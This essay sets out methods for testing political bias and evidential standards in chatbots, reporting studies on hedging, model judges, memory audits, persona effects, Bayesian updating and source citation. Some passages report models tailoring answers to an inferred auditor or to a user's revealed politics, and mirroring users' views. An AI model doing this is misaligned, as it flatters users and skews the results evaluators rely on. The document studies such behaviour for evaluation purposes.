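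Each question also needs several runs, since chatbots usually vary their answers from one run to the next. Even when researchers switch off this random variation, small changes in wording affect the answers. Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence of their prompts, which should have made no difference, and the answers changed substantially. Using that change as a baseline, they found that swapping the countries added 1.24 points in the contested pairs and 0.57 in the controls. Without the baseline, a researcher would have mistaken much of the models' general inconsistency for unequal treatment.

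Political vocabulary has a more systematic effect. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same policy questions worded in each side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 per cent for closed models. The paired terms are not exact synonyms, so the models may partly be responding to a slightly different question, but a test written entirely in one side's vocabulary would still give a misleading result. The remedy is to write each contested question in both vocabularies and in the plainest terms available, then report the spread of results as well as the average.

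A questionnaire may also hint at who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models partly tailor their answers to the kind of person they infer is asking. If models associate political questionnaires with left-leaning academics, the format itself causes some of the measured lean. Questions worded like those of ordinary users reduce this risk.

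### Counting words and asking people

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words such as "may" and "however". A counting program applies the same rule to every answer, and anyone can rerun it. But it treats "The drug may cause drowsiness" and "It may sound plausible, but it is false" alike, though the second sentence rejects a claim outright. Longer answers also contain more of these words, so researchers should divide the count by the number of claims. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the difficulty of choosing what to compare. A test that compared only the length of two answers would not detect that one used more persuasive language, and a test that required "although" in the same position in both would fail nearly every model.

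People can judge the meaning of an answer, but what they judge depends on what they are asked. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 people in the United States rated the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Because both groups agreed, it is hard to dismiss the ratings as partisan complaints, at least for the models available in early 2025.

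However, perceived slant has the same weakness as a political-leaning score. One model answered that the death penalty should be abolished because it allows no second chance, without mentioning deterrence. Raters saw the answer as left-leaning, which could reflect its moral position, the missing evidence or both. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, also points out that an answer can seem neutral to users without being factually correct, and vice versa.

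Narrower instructions would help raters agree. Raters could mark whether an answer asserts a claim, qualifies it or declines to judge, and whether each qualification names a specific uncertainty. They would still disagree on some answers. People who compared pairs of answers for Anthropic agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time.

### Using a model as the judge

Most recent studies use model judges because large panels of people are expensive. Model judges can score thousands of answers in a day, but some of their errors would especially distort a study of hedging.

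In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote short factual answers in an assertive form and in a hedged form that began with words such as "I think" or "probably". They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, which of two answers was more correct, with ties allowed. When both answers were correct, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. But when only the hedged answer was correct, it chose the assertive one in just two of 1,280 comparisons.

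The judge's preference for assertive answers disappeared when it scored one answer at a time, accepting 99.8 per cent of the correct assertive answers and 99.9 per cent of the correct hedged ones. An earlier pilot that also scored answers singly seemed to show a large penalty for hedging, with 95 per cent of assertive answers accepted against 60 per cent of hedged ones, but much of that gap came from awkward Hindi phrasing. A study that asks a judge to pick the better of two answers could therefore mark a model down for hedging even when the hedge is appropriate. Scoring answers singly avoids this, at least for short factual answers and this judge.

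Newer or larger judges can still be biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, including a bias towards answers that cite an authority, and found severe problems in most of the judges. Researchers can check for some of these problems by including answers whose correct score they already know. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning answer and one balanced answer. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, with positive numbers meaning left. The judges could tell the answers apart, but they scored the balanced answer as left-leaning, so a model with a score of +15 on this scale might be balanced.

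Judges can also agree often and still apply different standards. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide whether a model had been equally helpful with two opposing political requests, then compared its verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The two agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs. However, both judges rated most pairs even-handed, and two judges who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such chance agreement, was only 0.55, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

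The disagreements between GPT-5 and Claude as graders followed a pattern, according to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was only a statement that the issue was complex and that people had different views. It also passed some pairs in which one side received a deeper and better-supported argument. Claude marked both kinds as uneven. These cases matter for evidential standards, and whether they count as uneven depends on which grader is used. The graders also had different thresholds for hedging. To make their results match, Anthropic had to count an answer as hedged when Claude gave that verdict a probability of only 10 per cent, instead of the usual 50.

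*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three people and three model judges score the political slant of 100 answers, drawn from the condition on which the model judges agreed least. The average human and model scores had a correlation of 0.63, so the model scores accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the human ones. That may be enough to compare large groups of answers, but it is too weak to judge single answers.

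A judge may also have a political slant, and masking can test for this. Abboud and colleagues replaced the country names in the prompts and answers, then had the same judge score them again. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement between the masked and unmasked rounds was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when the judge repeated the unmasked round. Masking lowered the scores of contested pairs by only 0.2 points more than those of fictional pairs, so the country names explained little of the result. Abboud and colleagues also showed the judge each pair in both orders and used a second judge, which gave higher scores throughout but ranked the models almost identically.

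Masking is harder when the subject itself is contested. A researcher can replace "raising the minimum wage" with "Policy X" and "employment" with "Outcome Y", but any judge will recognise an answer about abortion even with its terms replaced. In such cases, human raters from both sides are the better check.

### Analysing the results

In the invented example, matching left hedging rates of 45 and 35 per cent. Suppose each rate comes from 200 answers. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, is

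√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 0.5 to 19.5 points.

The researcher may conclude that the model probably hedges more on contested questions than on neutral ones with similar expert disagreement. The gap could be anywhere from half a point, which would hardly matter, to 19 points, which would be obvious to regular users. Cutting the margin of error from 9.5 points to 5 would take about 730 answers in each group.

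The researcher can't conclude that politics caused the remaining gap, because the two sets could still differ in their stakes or in the strength of the evidence. The figures also don't show whether the model hedges too much about politics or is overconfident about everything else. They don't show whether it treats left and right alike, either.

Even this modest conclusion requires 200 independent answers. If the researcher asked 20 questions ten times each, the ten answers to one question would resemble one another. Treating them as independent would make the error look too small, so *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related answers. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the variance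 is 5.5 times larger, and the interval widens to about −12 to 32 points. Adding new questions therefore usually narrows the interval more than repeating old ones.

Pairing can recover some precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question, and the same logic applies to matched pairs of questions. If the researcher pairs each contested question with a neutral one on which experts agree to the same extent, the hedging rates in the table imply an interval of about 1.8 to 18.2 points for 200 independent pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single statistical model that can handle related questions and several language models at once.

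Researchers who test many topics are likely to find some differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. They can correct for this if they count every comparison they made, not only those they publish. Fixing the hypotheses and the analysis in advance, as Timoneda did, makes the count easier to trust.

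The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) paired 58 political prompts with harmful non-political requests of similar severity and compared four US models with four Chinese ones. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points wider on the political prompts. Despite the careful matching, eight models were too few for a reliable comparison. Of the 70 possible ways to divide them into two groups of four, 17 gave a result at least as large as 18.4 points, and leaving out the two most permissive US models reduced the estimate to −0.9.

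### Testing real accounts

A clean test uses a blank conversation, but many people's chatbots already have information about them, which can change whether a model answers. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking about abortion. Claude took a position for 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else, while GPT answered everyone and mirrored their views. Timoneda counted answers without a position as refusals and kept them in the results. Discarding them would have hidden most of Claude's unequal treatment.

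*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a test that used people's own accounts. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent each question from the user's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

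The repeated answers show how much ChatGPT varies by chance. The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two answers without memory. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an open endorsement.

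These shifts are small, and a test with blank accounts would have missed them. The evidence on sources is less settled. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the findings, in which answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. In the version published nine days later, the researchers report no substantial differences in sources or tone and attribute the slant to what the answers emphasise. They call their analysis preliminary.

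Even with memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location. If these details also affect the answers, comparing answers with memory on and off understates how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. The audit also contained only election questions, so it cannot show whether memory changes answers about politics more than answers on other topics. To find out, researchers would have to send matched neutral questions through the same accounts.

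## Testing how a model weighs the evidence it is given

A model may give an uneven answer because it recalls more studies on one side or finds more of them in a web search. Researchers can rule this out by supplying the evidence themselves. They can then check whether the model's conclusion follows from it.

### The same table under two labels

In 2013 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published a test of this kind for people. Each participant saw a table of four numbers and had to say which conclusion it supported. Some read that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they came from a study of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. The invented figures below work the same way.

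| As a skin-cream trial | As a gun-control study | Rash improved, or crime fell | Rash got worse, or crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | Cities with a ban | 200 | 100 |
| Patients who did not | Cities without a ban | 80 | 20 |

The right method is to compare proportions. The rash improved in 67 per cent of the patients who used the cream (200 of 300) and 80 per cent of those who did not (80 of 100), so the cream users did worse. In the crime version, the same numbers mean that crime fell in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of those without one. Someone who looks only at the largest number, 200, might conclude that the cream works or that the ban reduces crime. Swapping the two column headings reverses the right answer without changing the arithmetic.

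The two labels and two sets of headings make four versions of the table. If a model makes more errors about guns than about skin cream, its accuracy differs by topic. If it makes more errors on one gun version than on the other, its accuracy differs by which side the data favor. Prior beliefs matter less here than in most tests, because the question is what the table shows, and a model can answer correctly while doubting that the study is right about handgun bans. Kahan and colleagues gave the task to people and found that those who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream version. On the gun version, answers split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate.

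A model that works out both percentages every time will get all four versions right, so the task is less informative about it. Such a model might still apply uneven standards to evidence with no single correct reading, such as a study with a debatable control group.

### Models with and without a persona

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a numerical task of this type and a second task, telling true news headlines from false ones. They also assigned the models eight personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Models with political personas were up to 90 per cent more likely to evaluate the gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. This is a relative increase, so a model that read 40 per cent of the unwelcome tables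 correctly, for example, would read 76 per cent of the welcome ones correctly. Models with personas were up to 9 per cent worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the same models without personas. Prompts designed to correct the bias mostly failed.

Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect was smaller. It is also unclear whether the errors are a fault in the model, because someone who asks it to answer as a committed conservative or liberal may be asking for that person's mistakes too. But companies and users do assign such roles, and a user who wants a character's tone of voice may not expect worse arithmetic.

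Pate and colleagues found that ten models failed to reproduce the results of four human experiments. Their main tests gave the models no personas, only the cues in the original material. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law and learned where the parties stood on it. Some were also told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which moved their opinions towards their party's position. Another experiment described the parties as either close together or far apart on oil drilling and on the DREAM Act, a bill about immigrants who had arrived as children.

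The two sets of results are compatible if cues to party loyalty only affect a model with a political persona. Without one, the model has no party affiliation to justify. Pate and colleagues similarly suggest that any "motivations" in a model may depend heavily on its persona.

The studies also measured different things. A table has a right answer, so Dash and colleagues could count errors. Pate and colleagues compared the models' opinions with human averages. In that comparison, a model that weighed evidence unevenly in a way no human group does would have counted as a mismatch, so their result doesn't show the models were even-handed.

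This explanation fits less well with a finding by Pate and colleagues, who gave some of the models demographic profiles that matched the people in an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes. The models still did not respond as people had. Perhaps a demographic profile is a weaker instruction than a political identity, or nanotubes are too obscure to divide the parties. Researchers could test these possibilities by running all four versions of Kahan's task on the same models with no persona, a demographic one and a political one.

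In the replication, models' conclusions were also less closely related to their ratings of the arguments than people's were. In the two human experiments that measured both, support for a policy correlated with the rated strength of the arguments for it at 0.79 and 0.90 across conditions. For the models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. A test that collects only ratings will miss the problem when a model rates both sides' arguments fairly but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from those ratings.

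### Identical methods, opposite conclusions

The 1979 death penalty experiment suggests a test in which a model rates the method in two versions of a study that report opposite results. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a politically contested question.

The nearest equivalent is an informal trial described in *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), in which a language model compared two almost identical abstracts about whether coffee makes people walk faster. The model favoured the abstract with a statistically significant effect, although the other study had more participants. The trial used a single pair of abstracts and an early model, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but it suggests a problem that a political version should avoid. A model that favours a study finding job losses over one finding no effect may simply favour positive results. Both studies should therefore find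 an effect of the same size, such as a 3 per cent fall in employment and a 3 per cent rise.

The researcher would also need a matching pair of studies on a neutral topic, such as one finding that daylight saving time cuts electricity use by 3 per cent and another finding that it raises use by 3 per cent. A version of each study with the result removed would provide a baseline rating, showing whether a model marks down the unwelcome study, marks up the welcome one, or does both.

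A related experiment keeps the reasoning the same and changes who does it. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, first asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at an airline, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. The models rated the man as more likely to be the pilot. When told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, they revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Vitali and Banaji then gave the models some unrelated trivia, followed by a description of "Person X", who knew that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor.

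The models then rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People who had done the same exercise gave median ratings of 3 or 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of statistic.

The models' low ratings are partly defensible, however. In an earlier experiment, both models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero in at least 99 per cent of trials. If no nurse performs surgery, anyone who has performed it is a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally certain to be doctors. Person X's claim is then wrong, and a low rating for accuracy makes sense. It is harder to explain why all 840 of Claude's responses gave the statement the lowest possible rating for fairness. A version in which the evidence left some doubt about whether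 each person was a doctor would show whether the models reject an inference because it is mistaken or because it is unwelcome. Since the scenarios all concern gender, the experiment would also need one about a statistic that offends nobody.

### Comparing a model with Bayes' rule

Researchers can compare a model with itself instead of with people. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence and its posterior, then calculates what the posterior should have been.

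Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 40 per cent, and estimates that a certain finding would appear 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the finding should raise the odds from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent. If the model then reports only 50 per cent, it has raised the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of the 3 implied by its own estimates.

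Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that the model actually applied. A researcher can therefore compare the applied ratios for two mirror-image studies even if the model thought one conclusion much more likely from the start. The researcher also needs to compare the ratios that the model stated, because a model could call one side's study weak and the other's strong, update on both judgements exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and still have a double standard.

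Models do not follow the rule reliably on any subject. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models came closer to following it, at least among models that had not been through post-training. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) still found violations across a range of tasks. Some of the errors are systematic, and three kinds could be mistaken for political bias.

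Irrelevant text can lower a model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o school-level science questions with different kinds of evidence. Its average confidence in its answers was 93 per cent with no evidence and 99 per cent with a correct supporting passage. A passage that contradicted the right answer lowered it to 88 per cent, and a passage on an unrelated subject, which should have made no difference, lowered it to 86 per cent. If a model becomes less confident after reading an article against its position on immigration, the researcher therefore needs to know how much confidence it would have lost after reading an unrelated article.

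The order of the evidence can also matter, although under Bayes' rule it should not. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports courtroom-style tests in which models followed the rule fairly well overall, but their estimates of the probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence came after strong evidence. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the problem. A political test that always presents one party's evidence first cannot separate this effect from any preference between the parties.

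Third, bad news can move models more than good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator, then read new evidence that the patient was getting better or worse. Evidence of worsening moved the estimates more than matched evidence of improvement did. The difference was 5 percentage points for subtle evidence, 12 for moderate evidence and 20 for strong evidence. A patient with a low estimated risk has more room to get worse than to improve, but the gap remained for moderate and strong evidence after allowing for this. The danger of missing a decline doesn't justify the gap either, because higher stakes should change only the threshold for acting.

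Ventilators are not a partisan subject, but if the subject had been crime among immigrants, a researcher might have concluded that the models favoured the side that warns about crime. The researcher could check this by adding a topic on which the alarming evidence favours the other side, such as deaths from air pollution. If a model overreacted on only one of the two topics, that would point to a party preference rather than a general tendency to overreact to alarming evidence.

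### Arguments on debated issues

Most of these experiments use neutral questions, but *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) used 107 public debates from ProCon, an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* website that lists arguments for and against each position. Many are political, such as gun control, but some are not, such as whether golf is a sport. Five models answered each question with no arguments in the prompt, with arguments from one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers from both sides. Four more models answered the ten questions on which the first five disagreed most.

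The models generally moved towards the side with more arguments, but a single dissenting argument could have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, all of its answers opposed the law. When one argument in favour was added, only 7 per cent did. In a few cases, a model moved away from the side it was given arguments for. Arguments against banning TikTok, for example, made the smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 12 per cent more favourable to a ban.

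In one example, a model seemed to be swayed more easily by arguments for one side than for the other. Asked whether historic statues should come down, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split when it had no arguments to read. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal 93 per cent of the time. With the numbers reversed, it opposed removal only 59 per cent of the time, although its even starting point left equal room to move in either direction. But Triedman and Shmatikov used the website's arguments unaltered, without matching them for strength, so the arguments for removal may have been stronger.

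Their overall score, which they call open-mindedness, cannot settle whether a model uses different evidential standards. It counts a change only if the model's most common answer flips, so a model that went from 95 to 55 per cent in favour would score zero despite responding strongly to the arguments. The score also combines movement in both directions, so a model that moved only in response to arguments from the left could score the same as one that moved in response to both sides. And since they define their issues as matters of opinion, there is no likelihood ratio to show how far a model should have moved.

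### Reasoning that strengthens the first answer

A model can also become more confident by reasoning at length, without reading anything new. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025) measures whether this reasoning tends to reinforce the model's first answer.

The measure relies on what statisticians call the martingale property. Reasoners who follow Bayes' rule may expect to change their minds, but they cannot predict in which direction. Someone who is 70 per cent confident, and expects to be 80 per cent confident after thinking it over, has reason to be 80 per cent confident now. The average change in belief should therefore be zero, whatever the initial belief was. To test this, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many answers:

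change in belief = constant + slope × initial belief + error

The slope is the Martingale Score. The property requires a slope of zero. A slope of 0.1 means that starting 0.5 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, predicts a further upward shift of 0.05. He and colleagues call a positive slope "belief entrenchment."

The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in three domains. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the third domain, models read the abstract and reviews of a research paper and decided whether a conference should accept it. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the tested model's reasoning and estimated the probability of the claim after each step.

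The models reasoned either step by step or in a debate between two copies of the same model. In a third of the runs, a system prompt told the model to argue only for its existing view. The table gives average scores first for step-by-step reasoning, then for runs with no special instructions.

| Domain | All runs | No special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.100 |
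| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.086 |

These slopes are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. The figure of 0.086 for all runs in paper review is the average of the scores' absolute values. Three of the 18 scores were negative, and the average with signs included is about 0.06.

The study's abstract describes forecasting as especially prone to entrenchment, but the results show the opposite. With step-by-step reasoning, all 18 combinations of model and prompt scored higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting. A further analysis that included the debates also found the lowest scores on forecasting, and the highest on paper review. Topic could explain these differences, but the domains don't divide neatly into contested and neutral questions. Polymarket's questions include elections, and people on r/ChangeMyView also argue about films and table manners.

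A positive slope can also occur because the first answers were too close to 0.5. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to claims that are true 72 per cent of the time, and 0.3 to claims that are true 28 per cent of the time. If its reasoning corrects both errors, the answers that started at 0.7 rise by 0.02 and those that started at 0.3 fall by 0.02. The slope is 0.1, even though the reasoning has only made the answers more accurate.

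Where the outcome is known, accuracy can help decide between the two explanations. He and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In forecasting, the set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a score around 0.04 did worse, which supports the entrenchment explanation. But reasoning also brought the answers slightly closer to the truth on average, as it would if it were correcting overly cautious first answers, so both effects may be present.

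On r/ChangeMyView there are no outcomes to check, so overly cautious first answers could still explain the highest scores. A model that starts cautiously on a sensitive subject and commits itself a paragraph later would produce a positive slope even if it had weighed every argument fairly. Random errors by the judge lower the slope. If the judge rates a first answer 0.8 when 0.7 would be right, the later ratings will tend to be lower, and the model will look less entrenched than it is.

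A low score wouldn't prove that a model treats both sides alike. If reasoning moved every answer 0.1 towards the left's position, regardless of where it started, the slope would be zero and the shift would appear only in the constant. To detect this, a researcher would have to word every claim so that a higher probability favours the same side, then report the constant as well as the slope.

### Vague, contradictory and missing evidence

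A model's priors can influence its answer more when the evidence doesn't settle the question than when the evidence is clear and the model can simply report it. *Polistemics* tests this by asking GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on policy issues in the German and Dutch elections of 2025. In the standard version, each model received a passage in which the party explained its position. In other versions, the passage was vague, contradicted by a second passage, or missing.

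Three smaller models judged whether each answer represented the evidence accurately, avoided slanted language and expressed suitable certainty. In the German test, the average score was 97 per cent with clear evidence, 86 per cent with no evidence, 85 per cent with vague evidence and 80 per cent with contradictory evidence. In another version, the passage attributed to a party the position of one at the opposite end of the political range. Scores stayed within a point of those in the standard version, so the tested models usually reported clear evidence faithfully even when it conflicted with what they were likely to have learned about the party.

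When the evidence was vague, only 61 per cent of the answers acknowledged that the passage left the party's position unclear, and about a quarter added claims that the passage didn't support. When the evidence was contradictory, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first and ignored the other, while Claude mentioned both without covering either fully. In the German test, the first passage gave the party's real position, so the models may have been choosing the position that matched their training rather than the one that came first. The preference for the first position did not appear in the Dutch test.

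When the passages were missing, GPT declined to state a position every time and received full marks. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that they had no evidence but often answered from memory anyway, and *Polistemics* marks them down for this. Of the answers they gave from memory, 93 per cent of Claude's and 79 per cent of Qwen's matched the party's actual position. The lower marks are open to question because, under Bayes' rule, a model that receives no evidence should keep its prior, so reporting that prior and labelling it as memory isn't a misuse of evidence. A better objection is that parties change their positions, and a voter can't tell which of the remembered ones are out of date.

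Qwen came close to applying a double standard, because it relied on memory more for some parties than for others. When the passage was missing, its score for Die Linke, a German left-wing party, was 28 points below its score for the other parties, mainly because it answered from memory more often. Qwen did something similar in the Dutch test with both the left-wing SP and the far-right PVV, which makes a simple preference for left or right unlikely. A model may have stronger priors about some parties than about others. With two newer parties, the German BSW and the Dutch BBB, the models tended to merge contradictory passages into one position without detecting the conflict, perhaps because they had too little information about the parties.

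Averaged over all the versions, the gap between the best- and worst-treated German party was 5 points for GPT, 8 for Claude and 12 for Qwen. The test used one answer per question, and no human raters checked the judges' verdicts, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

Hiding the party names had little effect on most scores, with tone the main exception. When the real names were included, the models, especially GPT, softened the parties' language, and they softened the far-right AfD's most. With the names hidden, GPT softened their language less, and the AfD's score improved more than any other party's. The passages were otherwise the same, so the name itself accounts for part of the difference.

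Researchers could also use the design of *Polistemics* to test whether a model weighs evidence differently from topic to topic, by adding questions about companies that disagree on a technical standard for charging electric cars. Few voters have an opinion on that standard, and researchers could blur, contradict or remove each company's stated position in the same way as in the existing questions.

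## Testing which sources a model chooses

A chatbot with web search has to find evidence before it can weigh it. Two models with the same evidential standard could reach different conclusions about the minimum wage if one read research papers and the other read press releases from campaign groups.

### What a search returns and what a model cites

A model selects sources in two stages. It first turns the user's question into search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each. The model then reads some of those pages and cites a few of them in its answer. The selection can become uneven at either stage. For example, a model that searches for "minimum wage job losses" will get a different list of pages to choose from than one that searches for "minimum wage employment effects".

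To test the first stage, a researcher records the queries and results and sorts the pages by publisher type or political leaning. To test the second, the researcher gives the model a fixed set of pages and counts which ones it cites. Recording both stages for the same questions shows how much each contributes to an imbalance in the citations. Suppose a search returns three articles from left-leaning outlets for every two from right-leaning ones, and the model cites three left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning articles is 1.5 to 1 in the results and 3 to 1 in the citations, so the model's choice of sources doubled it. Someone who saw only the citations might attribute the whole imbalance to that choice.

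### The hidden-source test

One way to test the second stage is to hide the name of the outlet. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, did this with twelve mostly small models and 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same event. The test works as follows:

1. The model receives three articles about one event, from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet. The order varies, so that position cannot explain the result.
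2. A prompt tells the model to act as a news editor and choose the article it would publish, judging by journalistic standards.
3. In one condition the model sees each article's title, text and outlet. In another it sees only the title and text.
4. In three more conditions the researchers swap outlet names, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.
5. In the last condition the names are visible, but the prompt tells the model to ignore its preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article.

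Most of the models favoured left-leaning and centre outlets when they could see the names, and their choices tended to follow the names when the researchers swapped them. A model that judged only the text would have made the same choices whatever names were shown. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions did little to reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

Khan and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that shows how much the effect varies by model. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same content, put different outlets' names on them and asked models which story was better. If the names had no effect, every outlet would win half of its comparisons. The table shows the standard deviation of the outlets' win rates, in percentage points. It also shows the standard deviation for journals and conferences when the models compared paraphrases of the same research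 paper under their names.

| Model | News outlets | Journals and conferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| Phi-4 | 19.6 | 14.7 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 16.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.6 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 4.1 | 10.8 |
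| DeepSeek-Qwen | 16.3 | 8.6 |

With GPT-4.1-Mini, an outlet one standard deviation above average won about 68 per cent of its comparisons, although the stories had the same content. Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. The news outlet results clearly show this for Llama and Qwen, but in the GPT and Mistral families the smaller models had wider spreads. All twelve models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

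### Separating the outlet from the article

A search chatbot has to answer a question and cite something, which is a different task from choosing the best article. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested citation directly. They collected 1,340 news events from 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a right-leaning outlet and a question that both articles could answer. Five models answered each question and cited one of the two articles. The researchers ran every question with the articles in both orders, then calculated

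citation index = 100 × (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

An index of 0 means equal numbers of citations, and 100 means the model cited only left-leaning outlets. The researchers then removed the outlet names and finally swapped them between the two articles.

| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
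| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 |

When names were shown, all five models cited left-leaning outlets more often than right-leaning ones. The highest index, 10.6, corresponds to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. Dai and colleagues describe this as a 10.64 per cent greater likelihood of citing the left, but it means left-leaning outlets received about 24 per cent more citations.

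The index without names measures the effect of the articles, and the increase when names appear measures the effect of the outlets. For four models the outlets had the larger effect, as the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o is an exception, with an index of 5.1 without names and an increase of only 4.0 when they were added. If only the names mattered, swapping them would have changed its index with names from 9.2 to −9.2, but the model still leaned slightly left. The left-leaning articles may have been better written or better sourced. Human raters found the two articles equally relevant in 94 per cent of 50 sampled pairs, but the articles could still have differed in accuracy.

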